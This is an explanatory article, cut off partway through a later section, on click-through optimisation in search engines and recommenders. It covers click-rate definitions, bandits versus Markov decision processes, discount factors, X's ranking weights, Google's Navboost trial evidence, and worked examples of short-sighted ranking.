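# Click-through optimisation in search and recommendation: short-sighted objectives and their long-run effects on users

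## Background: clicks, rankings and time horizons

Click-through optimisation means choosing what to show people by predicting what they will click. Search engines use it, and so do recommender systems, the software behind video feeds, news pages and shop suggestions. The YouTube home page, for instance, shows a grid of video thumbnails, and YouTube records which ones came into view, which ones the viewer opened and how long she watched. The simplest measure of success scores each thumbnail one if the viewer opens it and zero if she ignores it.

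When a recommender is scored on the next click, the score is final within seconds. The viewer, however, may return every day for years, and what she watches this week may affect what she opens next month. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that systems that maximise clicks change their users. A common reply is that changing users would not improve a score that counts only the next click. Can optimising for the next click favour changing users, and can a system that starts with this objective come to optimise for more than the next click?

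### Impressions and click-through rate

An impression is one showing of one item to one person, though services differ on what counts. YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a thumbnail is visible for more than one second, and it excludes thumbnails in emails and on other websites. In Google search, a standard result counts once the results page loads, even if the user never scrolls down to it, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land, though Google describes an impression to site owners as someone seeing their page in the results.

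Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, which is also how Google defines it for site owners. A video whose thumbnail has had 2,000 impressions and 100 resulting views has a rate of 5%, which is ordinary. According to YouTube's *Impressions and click-through rate FAQ*, half of all channels and videos have rates between 2% and 10%. Rates from different services are hard to compare because the number of impressions depends on the counting rule. If a user sees three of the ten results on a page and clicks one, the page's rate is one in three when only the results seen count as impressions, and one in ten when every result on the loaded page counts.

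The rate also depends on who sees the item and where. According to the FAQ, a video's rate naturally falls when it gets many impressions, as on the home page, and may be higher when most impressions come from the channel's own page. A system that picks a video for one viewer therefore needs the probability that this viewer will click on this visit, rather than the video's average rate.

A click also does not show that the viewer liked what they found. YouTube tells video makers that a high click-through rate combined with a low average view duration is a sign of clickbait, and that its system is less likely to recommend such videos. An objective that awards one point per click therefore simplifies what YouTube does, but it is the easiest case to reason about, and most of the theoretical argument starts from it.

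### Policy, reward and horizon

*Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a streaming service that suggests one film each time a user logs in. The service starts with a context, which is whatever it knows about the user and the moment, such as her viewing history and the time of day. It then takes an action, here showing one film, and receives a reward, a number that represents the user's response. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given context. It may pick one film for each context or assign a probability to each film.

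The designer decides what earns a reward. In one version of the streaming example, the reward is 1 if the user watches the film to the end and 0 otherwise. With a click reward, the system receives 1 as soon as the user clicks. A greedy system chooses the item with the highest predicted reward, which for a click reward is the item most likely to be clicked. When a page has many slots, the simplest extension is to sort the candidates by predicted reward, producing a ranking, and fill the page from the top of that list.

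The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the system chooses an action. A system with a one-step horizon is short-sighted, or myopic. Each step is a decision and has no fixed length in time, as Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy by trial and feedback). The designer of a feed could treat each thumbnail, visit or day as a step. A one-step horizon covers much more time if the step is a day than if it is a thumbnail. Below, a step is one choice of what to show and the viewer's response to it.

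The chapter writes the quantity that a longer-sighted system maximises as a discounted sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the choice made at step t, Rₜ₊₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. Since nobody knows these rewards in advance, the system maximises the expected value of the sum. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how fast later rewards lose weight. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps later than the immediate response counts for about 0.35 of a click now. With γ at 0.5 it counts for about 0.001. Set γ to 0 and every term after the first disappears:

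Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁

This setting leaves only the immediate reward. Both the chapter and the survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) call an agent that uses it "myopic".

An invented example shows how much the choice between two videos can depend on γ. Suppose a sensational video has a 0.10 chance of a click today but leaves the viewer a little tired of the site, so that whatever the feed shows on each later visit has only a 0.05 chance. A duller video has a 0.08 chance today and leaves the chance at 0.08 on every later visit. With γ at 0, the sensational video ranks higher, at 0.10 against 0.08. With γ at 0.9, the sensational video is worth 0.55 (0.10 now plus 0.45 in discounted later clicks) and the duller one is worth 0.80. The duller video ranks higher whenever γ is above 0.4.

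The example works only because the sensational video affects later visits. Sutton and Barto note that if each action influences only the immediate reward, a myopic agent also maximises the full discounted sum by taking the best reward available at each step. Whether an engineer has to worry about γ therefore depends on what she assumes about the effect of today's choice on tomorrow's viewer, and the standard ways of setting up the problem build in different assumptions.

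### The same feed, framed three ways

**Supervised prediction.** An engineer trains a model on a log of past impressions from a video feed. Each row describes a viewer and a video and records whether the viewer clicked. The model estimates the probability of a click for a new row. The method treats the rows as independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a good model predicts accurately on rows outside its training data. The set-up includes no actions, so the model's outputs have no effect on later rows.

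A feed's own choices determine which responses appear in its log. Joachims and colleagues give the example of a service that has mostly shown superhero films. Its log contains many responses to superhero films and few to anything else, so an evaluation on that log can wrongly favour policies that show even more of them. A viewer who would have loved a Scandinavian thriller keeps getting films they like less. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013) make a related criticism that researchers often test recommenders against purchase records from sites that made no recommendations. Such a test can show whether the suggestions match what people bought anyway, but not how the suggestions would have changed their behaviour.

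The **contextual bandit** takes its name from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A player faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) applied this idea to the news panel on Yahoo's front page in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the current user and the available articles, picks an article, gets a payoff, and updates its estimates. It doesn't learn how the user would have responded to the other articles. The payoff is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected payoff is its click-through rate. On a log of more than 33 million events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the differences between users.

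This set-up does include actions and a kind of foresight. The stated aim is to maximise total clicks over many rounds, so the algorithm sometimes shows an article that looks worse to find out whether it really is. The later gain comes entirely from better estimates, because the set-up treats each new user as unaffected by anything the system showed before. Li and colleagues suggest that treating interactions as independent might be reasonable for different users. But on the video feed, where the same viewer comes back on Tuesday, it means assuming that Monday's videos had no effect on her.

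A Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. In a video feed, the state describes the viewer, and showing her a video can change that state. In recommender research, the state is usually based on the user's history. In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, a model compresses the sequence of items a user has interacted with into a state, which the policy uses to choose an action.

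Shani and colleagues apply the idea to an online shop. Their state is the list of the last few items a customer chose, one to five in their experiments. If the customer accepts a recommendation, the new item joins the list and the oldest drops off. They assume that recommending an item multiplies the chance that the customer picks it by a constant greater than one, and reduces the chance that the customer picks any other item. The shop can then count later purchases when it values a sale. In their example, it can suggest a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of success, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. If both bring the same profit, the recorder has the higher expected immediate reward. Camera buyers, however, tend to come back for accessories. By simple arithmetic, and ignoring discounting, the camera is the better suggestion if those later purchases bring in, on average, more than a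 fifth of the profit on the camera.

The paper does not establish that such a policy earns more in practice. Shani and colleagues could evaluate only the part of their model that predicts purchases, because testing the whole model would have required running it on a live site. The model also represents a change in the customer only as a change in a short list of purchases, which only partly reflects a real person's tastes and habits. Strictly, the framework requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, and no log of a person's behaviour comes close to recording all of that.

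One-step behaviour can therefore arise in two ways. In a Markov decision process with γ at 0, today's video can alter tomorrow's clicks, but those clicks are given no weight. In a contextual bandit, today's video is assumed not to affect tomorrow's clicks. Exploration aside, the two will pick the same video if they use the same estimates, and the viewer may change in either case. One-step behaviour of either kind is common. Joachims and colleagues concede that the bandit-style feedback in their own article "can be rather myopic", and *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a paper from Google Research, describes most practical recommenders of any importance as focused on local, myopic optimisation for individual users.

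### How search differs from recommendation

A person who types a search query states a need, at least roughly, and the results page can be judged by how well it meets that need. *Google Search Ads in the U.S.*, a filing in the antitrust case United States v. Google, emphasises that search ads respond to a "self-expressed declaration of intent", while other ads do not. A recommendation feed has no query, so it infers what a viewer might like from what she has watched before. Each recommended video she watches is added to the history the system uses to choose the next one.

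Search sessions also tend to be short. Someone looking up a train time leaves once she has it, whereas a feed has no natural end, and one sitting can run to dozens of choices. People return to both kinds of service, so both have long-run effects. But search relies largely on the query to choose results, while a feed relies on the user's accumulated history, so one choice has less room to shape the next in search. This is probably one reason the literature on how users change is mostly about recommenders.

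Clicks are harder to interpret in search. A searcher may click a result, find her answer and stop, or she may click, find nothing useful and return within seconds to try another link. Both cases add one to the click count. If she reads the answer on the results page and clicks nothing, the search counts as a failure. Search companies therefore record what happens after the click. Google's data include which link a user clicks, how long she hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly she clicks back, according to a passage from the court in the Google case quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. A trial document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* defines the company's click signal, historically, as the time a user stayed on a page before bouncing back to the results. Another filing in the case, *Google's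 Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, cites testimony from a Microsoft witness, Parakhin, that the search engine learns "which results are actually good or not" when earlier users have clicked on some results and read them, and clicked straight back from others.

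## How a system picks the result most likely to be clicked

A large video site has far more videos than it can examine closely before a viewer's home page loads. Recommenders and search engines therefore work in stages. A fast method narrows the collection to hundreds or thousands of candidates, a slower model estimates how this viewer would respond to each of them, and the system sorts the candidates and shows the top few. It then logs what the viewer does and uses the log to train the next version of the model.

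### From the whole collection to one page

The social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes these stages in the notes to the published code for its main feed, For You. When a user opens the feed, the system loads her recent activity and the list of accounts she follows. It collects recent posts by those accounts and searches everyone else's posts for ones that match her past behaviour.

That search relies on two neural networks. One represents the user as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other represents each post as a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. With lists of two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). The method is crude but fast. If it misses a post, the ranking model never scores that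 post, however likely the user was to click.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked, and the ranking model scores what remains. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read a later release of the code with the help of AI, a request gathers a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed. The other 15 are spares, because a final check removes some posts after ranking.

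The system adjusts the feed after the model scores the posts. According to the same source, a second post from one author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so one author can't fill the page. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system adds advertisements last and may move ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable content.

### Predicting the click

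The textbook model for the scoring stage is logistic regression. It adds up evidence about the viewer and the item, then turns the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x records a fact about the impression, such as 1 if the viewer has watched this channel before and 0 if not. Each w is the weight on that fact, and b is a starting value. Suppose b is −3 and the weight for a familiar channel is 1. Then z is −3 for a video from an unfamiliar channel, which gives a click probability of 0.047, and −2 for one from a familiar channel, which gives 0.119.

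Training sets the weights. For each logged impression, y is 1 if the viewer clicked and 0 if she did not, and the log loss measures how wrong the prediction was:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the model predicted a click probability of 0.119, the loss is 2.13 if the viewer clicked and 0.13 if she didn't. The training program then moves each weight in proportion to (y − p) times x. A click pushes the weight for a familiar channel up by 0.881 of a step, and an impression without a click pushes it down by 0.119. These pushes cancel out when 11.9% of such impressions end in a click, so training settles where the predicted probability matches the click-through rate for impressions of that kind. The calculation doesn't include whether the viewer enjoyed the video or came back the next day.

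Large platforms now use neural networks for this step. X ranks posts with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which it adapted from the language model Grok-1. The network's inputs are the candidate posts and the sequence of things the user has liked, replied to and shared. In the May 2026 version, its outputs are probabilities for 15 responses to each post, including a click. The transformer learns from the sequence which parts of a user's history are informative, so engineers don't have to choose the x's by hand as they do for a logistic model. X claims to have removed every hand-made feature from the system. Such networks usually still end in a logistic function and are trained with the log loss, so the arithmetic above still applies.

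X also prevents the candidates from affecting one another's scores. A post's score depends only on the post and the user, so the system can store scores and reuse them if she refreshes the feed within three minutes, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. However, the model cannot detect that two candidates are nearly the same, so the rules that spread out authors and topics have to run after scoring.

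### Three videos, with and without bids

Suppose the model estimates how likely one viewer is to click on each of three videos: 0.08 for football highlights, 0.05 for a cookery lesson and 0.03 for a camera review. If the reward is a click, the greedy choice is to show the football highlights first. A page with three slots lists the videos from most to least likely to be clicked.

Now suppose that all three are advertisements and that each advertiser pays only when someone clicks. The site's expected income from one showing is the price of a click times the probability of a click. If each advertiser pays what it bids, the order reverses:

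| Video | Click probability | Place by clicks | Bid per click | Bid × probability | Place by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 0.08 | 1 | $0.40 | $0.032 | 3 |
| Cookery lesson | 0.05 | 2 | $1.00 | $0.050 | 2 |
| Camera review | 0.03 | 3 | $2.00 | $0.060 | 1 |

Ad auctions usually start by scoring each ad as its bid times its click probability. They often add terms for ad quality and charge the winner less than its bid.

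Ranking ads also requires accurate probabilities, which training with log loss encourages. To sort ordinary videos by clicks, a model only has to get the order right. If a faulty model output the square of each probability (0.0064, 0.0025 and 0.0009), the football would still come first and the camera review last. But if the system multiplied those squares by the bids, the football would also come first among the ads, even though it brings in the least money.

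### Why raw clicks mislead

People look at the top of a page more than at the bottom, so an item placed higher gets more clicks whatever its merits. Google had this problem with an early signal that compared how often it had shown a link with how often users had clicked it. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of a call with Google's vice president of Search that became an exhibit in the antitrust case, gives the query "currency conversion" as an example. The first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it gets more clicks because it is first. A ranking that relied on the raw signal would have kept it there. A Google engineer later changed the signal to account for position.

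The standard correction starts by splitting a click into two events. The viewer has to notice the item, and then she has to choose it:

P(click) = P(notices the item in this position) × P(clicks, having noticed it)

The probability that a user looks at a given position is called its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity of the position where it happened, so a click in a position that few people look at counts for more.

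In the earlier example, suppose the football highlights have always appeared at the top of the page and the camera review in third place. Over 1,000 impressions each, the football got 80 clicks and the review got 30, so the model estimated click probabilities of 0.08 and 0.03. If everyone notices the top position but only 30% of viewers notice the third, each click on the review counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 clicks, and its 30 clicks become 100. Among viewers who noticed it, the review has a click probability of 0.10, against 0.08 for the football, so the model had the two in the wrong order.

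The direct way to measure propensities, the chances that viewers notice each position, is to show the same video at the top for a random half of viewers and third for the others. If the third position gets 30 clicks for every 100 at the top, its propensity is 0.3 relative to the top. Correcting clicks this way assumes that position changes only whether people look, but some people may click the first result because they trust the site's ranking. Very small propensities also make the estimate noisy. If only one viewer in a hundred notices a position, each click there counts as a hundred, so one accidental click can distort the estimate. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, which adds a little bias.

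The same weighting helps with the superhero-heavy log that Joachims and colleagues described. Suppose the streaming service picks at random on each of 1,000 logins, with a 98% chance of a superhero film and a 2% chance of a Scandinavian thriller. Users finish 490 of the 980 superhero films and 12 of the 20 thrillers. Superhero films have the higher raw total, but dividing each total by the probability of showing that type of film gives estimates of 500 superhero films and 600 thrillers finished per 1,000 showings. The thriller looks better, although with only 20 showings the difference could be luck. If the service had never shown the thriller, there would be no responses to weight.

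### Showing uncertain items to learn about them

If a new video happens to get few clicks at first, a greedy system may never show it again. Exploration means showing it again, at the risk of losing a click now.

The simplest way to explore is to set aside a small share of impressions, perhaps 5%, for random candidates. Other methods direct exploration to items whose click rates are most uncertain. An upper-confidence rule, which Li and colleagues used for Yahoo's news panel, ranks each item by its estimated click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an established video has 500 clicks from 10,000 impressions and a new one has 4 clicks from 100. The raw rates are 5% and 4%, so a greedy system shows the established video. But the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone may have shifted a rate, is about 0.2 percentage points for the established video and 2 points for the new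 one. Adding two standard errors to each rate gives scores of 5.4% and 7.9%, so the upper-confidence rule shows the new video. The bonus shrinks as impressions accumulate, and if the new video does badly over the next thousand, the system stops showing it.

A third approach, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible click rate at random for each item and shows the item with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for items whose click rates are uncertain, so the system sometimes shows those items.

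According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's ranking code can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions to about the fifteenth or sixteenth slot if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. The code also contains a version that samples from a range of plausible like rates, but X has it switched off by default. A post fifteen places down does little harm to the feed if it performs badly, but the system also gathers data on it slowly because fewer people scroll that far.

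### What Google Search does with clicks

Litigation revealed some of how Google treats clicks. In *United States v. Google*, the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia required the company to share some of its click data with competitors, and the dispute over that remedy made parts of its ranking system public.

The best-documented click signal is Navboost. The US Department of Justice exhibit on the Nayak call defines it as a measure of how often users click on a given page for a given query, with separate figures by location and device type. It is a look-up table rather than a predictive model, and a witness at trial called it "just a giant table". For the query "umass", the table might show that most people on phones in Boston clicked on the university's home page. A related system, Glue, does the same for everything else on the results page,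 such as maps and images.

Navboost uses the most recent 13 months of data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia estimated that Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much. The 13-month window determines only how much past data goes into an estimate, not how far into the future the system considers when it chooses a result. A system could train on ten years of logs and still choose whatever is most likely to get the next click, or train on last week's logs and take the next month of visits into account.

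The length of the window probably depends more on how a signal works. A table of past clicks is useful only for queries people have typed before, so more months of data cover more queries. RankEmbed, another Google signal, is a neural network that turns queries and pages into embeddings, much as X does with users and posts, and it can match a query to a page that doesn't contain the query's exact words. The court found that it trains on a fraction of 70 days of logs plus scores from human raters, while the Nayak notes describe a sample from a single month. Either way, this is a small share of Google's data, and the court noted that RankEmbed gave better results than earlier models while using a hundredth as much training data.

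Ranking also uses much evidence besides clicks. Notes of another call, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), list three main groups of signals: topicality, Navboost and quality. Topicality estimates a page's relevance to the query from the links pointing to it, the words on it, and clicks. Quality concerns trustworthiness and depends largely on the site rather than the query. These groups draw on more than 100 raw signals. Each top-level signal is a sum of logarithms of raw signals, which reduces the effect of very large numbers, so an increase from 100 to 200 adds as much as one from 10,000 to 20,000.

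Kim said engineers craft almost all of these signals by hand so they can find the fault when something breaks, and he called this a big advantage over Bing. X boasts that it has done the opposite. Both sets of notes record Google employees talking to Google's own expert witness while the company was fighting the data-sharing order, so the employees had reason to stress how much skilled work a rival could copy from the data.

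Nayak also said that Google avoids simply "predicting clicks", because people can easily manipulate clicks and because clicks are a poor guide to whether a search went well. The trial record gives this some support in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), which reproduces a table from Google's own expert. According to the table, Google searches for the Navboost settings that produce the highest scores from human raters. Google therefore treats clicks as evidence about pages and uses the raters' scores to decide how far to trust that evidence, whereas a feed that ranks by predicted clicks aims to maximise the clicks themselves.

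The parties at trial disputed how much the clicks contribute. Google's expert, Edward Fox, tested what happened when the company retrained six ranking components with less user data. On a scale based on human ratings of the top five results, quality changed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing on the same scale was 3.924 points, so user data seemed to explain about 3% of it. For comparison, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by roughly half a point.

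Oard, who gave evidence against Google's position, argued that Fox's test missed most of the benefit. The test left many components unchanged, and Fox never claimed to have retrained Glue. It also held the system fixed at one point in time, which hides the value of fresh data. Google runs a fast version of Glue on the last 24 hours of logs, with a delay of about ten minutes. After the attack in Nice, people who typed "nice pictures" wanted news from the French city, and recent clicks helped the system stop showing them pretty images. Oard's argument is stronger, because Fox compared more click data with less in only six components, and a small difference there is compatible with clicks being essential to the whole system. The court reached a similar view and called user data a critical input at every stage of a search.

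### When the results page answers the question

AI-written answers give people less reason to click, so search engines get fewer click signals. Google's AI Overviews put a paragraph written by a language model on the results page. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can read the answer there and leave, and Navboost records no click. Other questions go to chatbots and never reach Google. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that tens of millions of people now use chatbots to gather information they used to look for through search, though it did not think chatbots were close to replacing search engines.

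Searches for a fact probably lose the most clicks, while searches for a particular site or something to buy probably lose fewer, since the user still has to visit a site. The remaining clicks then come from a different mix of searches than before, and a model trained on them could misjudge the searches that produce few clicks. Google can still use other signals, because Glue also logs hovers and time on the results page. But a long pause over an AI Overview could mean that the answer was useful or that it was confusing.

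The AI answers draw on past clicks to some extent. According to the US Department of Justice exhibit, Google's Gemini app can base its responses on pages found by a product called FastSearch, which Nayak's team cited as proof of RankEmbed's quality. Clicks from ordinary searches helped train RankEmbed. Google also uses "Search data" to train the model that writes AI Overviews, although the court complained that nobody had explained what kind or how much. Google considered training the underlying Gemini models on clicks and queries but decided the benefit didn't justify it.

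### Adding up clicks, likes and complaints

It is hard to tell from a click what happened next, so large feeds also predict other responses. They estimate how long a user will spend on a post (dwell time) and how likely they are to like, reply to, share, hide or report it. They can also predict survey answers. A site asks a small sample of users whether they were glad to have seen an item, then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers.

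A weighted sum joins these predictions into one score. X gives the formula as:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(responseᵢ)

X gives positive weights to the responses it wants and negative weights to complaints. These weights matter a great deal, and for a long time outsiders could only guess at them. Twitter published a set when it first released its code. X's release in early 2026 left them out, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, so readers could see that a block counted against a post but not how heavily. X published weights again in August 2026, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

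The following figures come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, except for viewing time, which comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote or direct-message share | 5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Mute | about −59 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. If the model estimates a one in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points. A rise of about five percentage points in the predicted chance of a like would offset that loss.

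Two invented posts show how the sum works. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. A political jibe has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.03% chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0702, or about 0.100. The jibe ranks higher because the viewer is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. The formula gives every reply the same weight, whether friendly or furious.

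In an August 2026 post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, whom the article calls X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait, so X had boosted it for friends' posts. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an extra 15 on top of the usual 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The extra applies when two people follow each other and the post is an original one. At a weight of 20, the holiday photo would score about 0.227 if it came from a friend, and would easily beat a stranger's jibe. Bier said that ragebait had fallen sharply as a result, though Engadget's writer had not noticed a drop.

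Platforms often adjust their ranking weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, and Twitter had already updated its first published set once by the time the institute wrote about it. The responses in X's published list all concern the post on the screen, so a sum of likes, replies and reports describes the user's reaction more fully than a click does but covers the same single step. A platform can look further ahead by also predicting how long the session will last or whether the user will return.

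## Why click maximisers are called short-sighted

According to the usual argument, a system that ranks by predicted clicks never gives up a click now to get more clicks later. The argument has three premises:

1. The training label for each logged impression is the immediate response, such as a click.
2. Training treats each impression as independent of what the system showed before, so Monday's choice gets no credit for a click on Tuesday.
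3. When a viewer arrives, the system shows the item with the highest prediction.

If all three premises hold, each item's score estimates only the chance of a click on this impression, and the system picks the item with the highest score. An item that would bring the viewer back next week gets no extra points for that. This conclusion is only about what the system trades off, so a feed that satisfies every premise can still change a viewer's tastes. Each premise is false of some real systems.

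### The label is the immediate response

*UniRank* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 recent ranking models on data from video, advertising and shopping sites. In the traditional training scheme it describes, each new impression adds one term to the loss, typically for a click. The paper's own scheme trains on every event in a user's history, including items the user ignored, and predicts several kinds of response at once. But each prediction is still about the response to one item at one moment. Likes, shares and seconds of viewing are immediate in the same way, so X's weighted sum also fits the premise.

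Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, uses labels that don't fit the "short-sighted" description, because they depend on what users do after a click. Opening an image there brings up related ones, which the user can open in turn. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a label for the first image that adds up what the user saves, downloads or screenshots in the rest of the session, with less weight on later actions. Suppose a user opens an image on Monday and saves nothing afterwards. On Tuesday she opens another, then saves the first and fourth images that follow. If each save is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, Monday's image gets a label of 0 and Tuesday's gets 1 + 0.9³, or about 1.73. A label that recorded only whether she opened the image would be 1 for both. A model trained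 to predict these sums favours images that lead to more saves, downloads and screenshots, although the sums still leave out anything that happens after the session.

Surveys can also measure more than a user's immediate response, depending on what they ask. A question straight after a video measures that response more carefully than a click does, whereas a question about the past month covers many choices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) notes that some platforms survey users to identify long-term value.

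### Each impression counts separately

Whether a system trained on immediate clicks is short-sighted depends on how it learns from them. Reinforcement learning can follow each viewer across visits and credit Monday's recommendation with part of Tuesday's click. Supervised learning and contextual bandits don't link the visits. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) write in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* that these methods treat every visit as a new user drawn at random from the site's customers.

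They illustrate the consequence with a car maker's website. One policy offers every visitor a discount at once, and people either take it or leave. Another starts with an attractive finance deal and keeps the discount for a later visit. In an invented example, 100 people visit once under the first policy and 10 click. Under the second, 100 people visit four times each and click 20 times in total. With one offer per visit, the click-through rate is 10% for the first policy and 5% for the second. But the second gets 0.2 clicks per person, compared with 0.1 for the first. A method that treats the 400 visits as coming from 400 different people will prefer the first policy.

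Theoretical work still commonly assumes that the items a system shows don't affect users' later behaviour. For example, *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026) models a user who looks along a row of items and stops at some point. The stopping point doesn't depend on which items the system shows, and the model draws a new one independently each round. In this model, a dull row therefore can't make the user stop sooner or stay away the next day.

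A click maximiser that takes a long history as input is still short-sighted. The longest history in one *UniRank* dataset has 228,030 events, although the main tests use only 100. When a viewer clicks a video on Tuesday, training on that click may improve how the model uses what she watched on Monday, but it doesn't raise the score of Monday's video for having led to the click.

The independence assumption is false in reality because the same viewers come back. This does not settle whether repeated retraining on their responses can restore some of the missing credit.

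### The highest prediction wins

This premise does not hold for systems that explore. For example, the greedy ad system that Theocharous and colleagues tested usually shows the offer with the highest prediction but occasionally picks one of the others at random, a rule called ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). The argument's conclusion is therefore strictly false for any system that explores, because it gives up some clicks now and may gain more later. But the gain comes only from better estimates, since random picks do not favour items that would make viewers more willing to click in future.

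Hand-written rules also violate the premise. When X cuts the score of a second post by the same author, that post can rank below one with a lower predicted response. The engineer who wrote the rule may well have been thinking of users who get bored and leave, but the ranking model does not account for that effect.

A system can also choose greedily and still have a long horizon. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Meta in which a model estimates a user's purchases, sign-ups and similar actions over many days. In the theory behind the method, the system picks the item with the highest estimate, though in practice the team only adjusted the existing ad auction to favour such items. As in a click maximiser, a model scores the candidates and the system sorts them. The difference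 is what the score estimates, which depends on the labels and on how training links one visit to the next.

### Two feeds where the greedy choice loses

Suppose a feed shows posts one at a time, and users leave the first time they don't click. Users click a cat post with probability 0.5. They click a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks one becomes so fond of pandas that they click every panda post after it.

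| Posts in the session | Expected clicks, all cats | Expected clicks, all pandas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

If the feed shows cats, half of the remaining users leave at every post, so the average number of clicks per user is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never reaches 1. If it shows pandas, 60% of users leave at once and the other 40% click every post, so the average is 0.4 times the number of posts.

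A one-step system compares a 0.5 chance of a click on a cat post with a 0.4 chance on a panda post, and shows the cat. Even if the user clicks it, she still hasn't clicked a panda post, so the comparison is the same at the second post. The system therefore shows cats however long the session is, and with five posts it gets less than half the clicks it could have had. A system that also counts later clicks will choose pandas if it gives those clicks enough weight. With two posts, pandas are better when the discount factor γ is above about 0.67. With five posts, γ only has to exceed about 0.34 because there are more later clicks to gain.

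*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. If performance means clicks over the whole session, the incentive to create panda fans is present in a five-post feed but hidden from the one-step system.

The same system shows an existing panda fan pandas from the start, because her chance of clicking a panda post is 1. But it won't show other users posts they are less likely to click now in order to turn them into fans. If it also explores by occasionally showing random posts, some users will become panda fans, and the system will then keep showing them pandas.

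The panda feed gains by changing its users. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, give an example in which users never change and the short-sighted policy still does badly. (Churn means users leaving.) There are two equally common types of user, and the system can't tell which type has arrived. It knows the probability that each type will like each of two categories:

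| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The session ends the first time the user dislikes a recommendation. The short-sighted policy recommends category 2, which has the better average. It updates its estimate of the user's type after each like, but a like for category 2 raises the probability of type B only from 50% to 50.6%, so the policy keeps recommending category 2.

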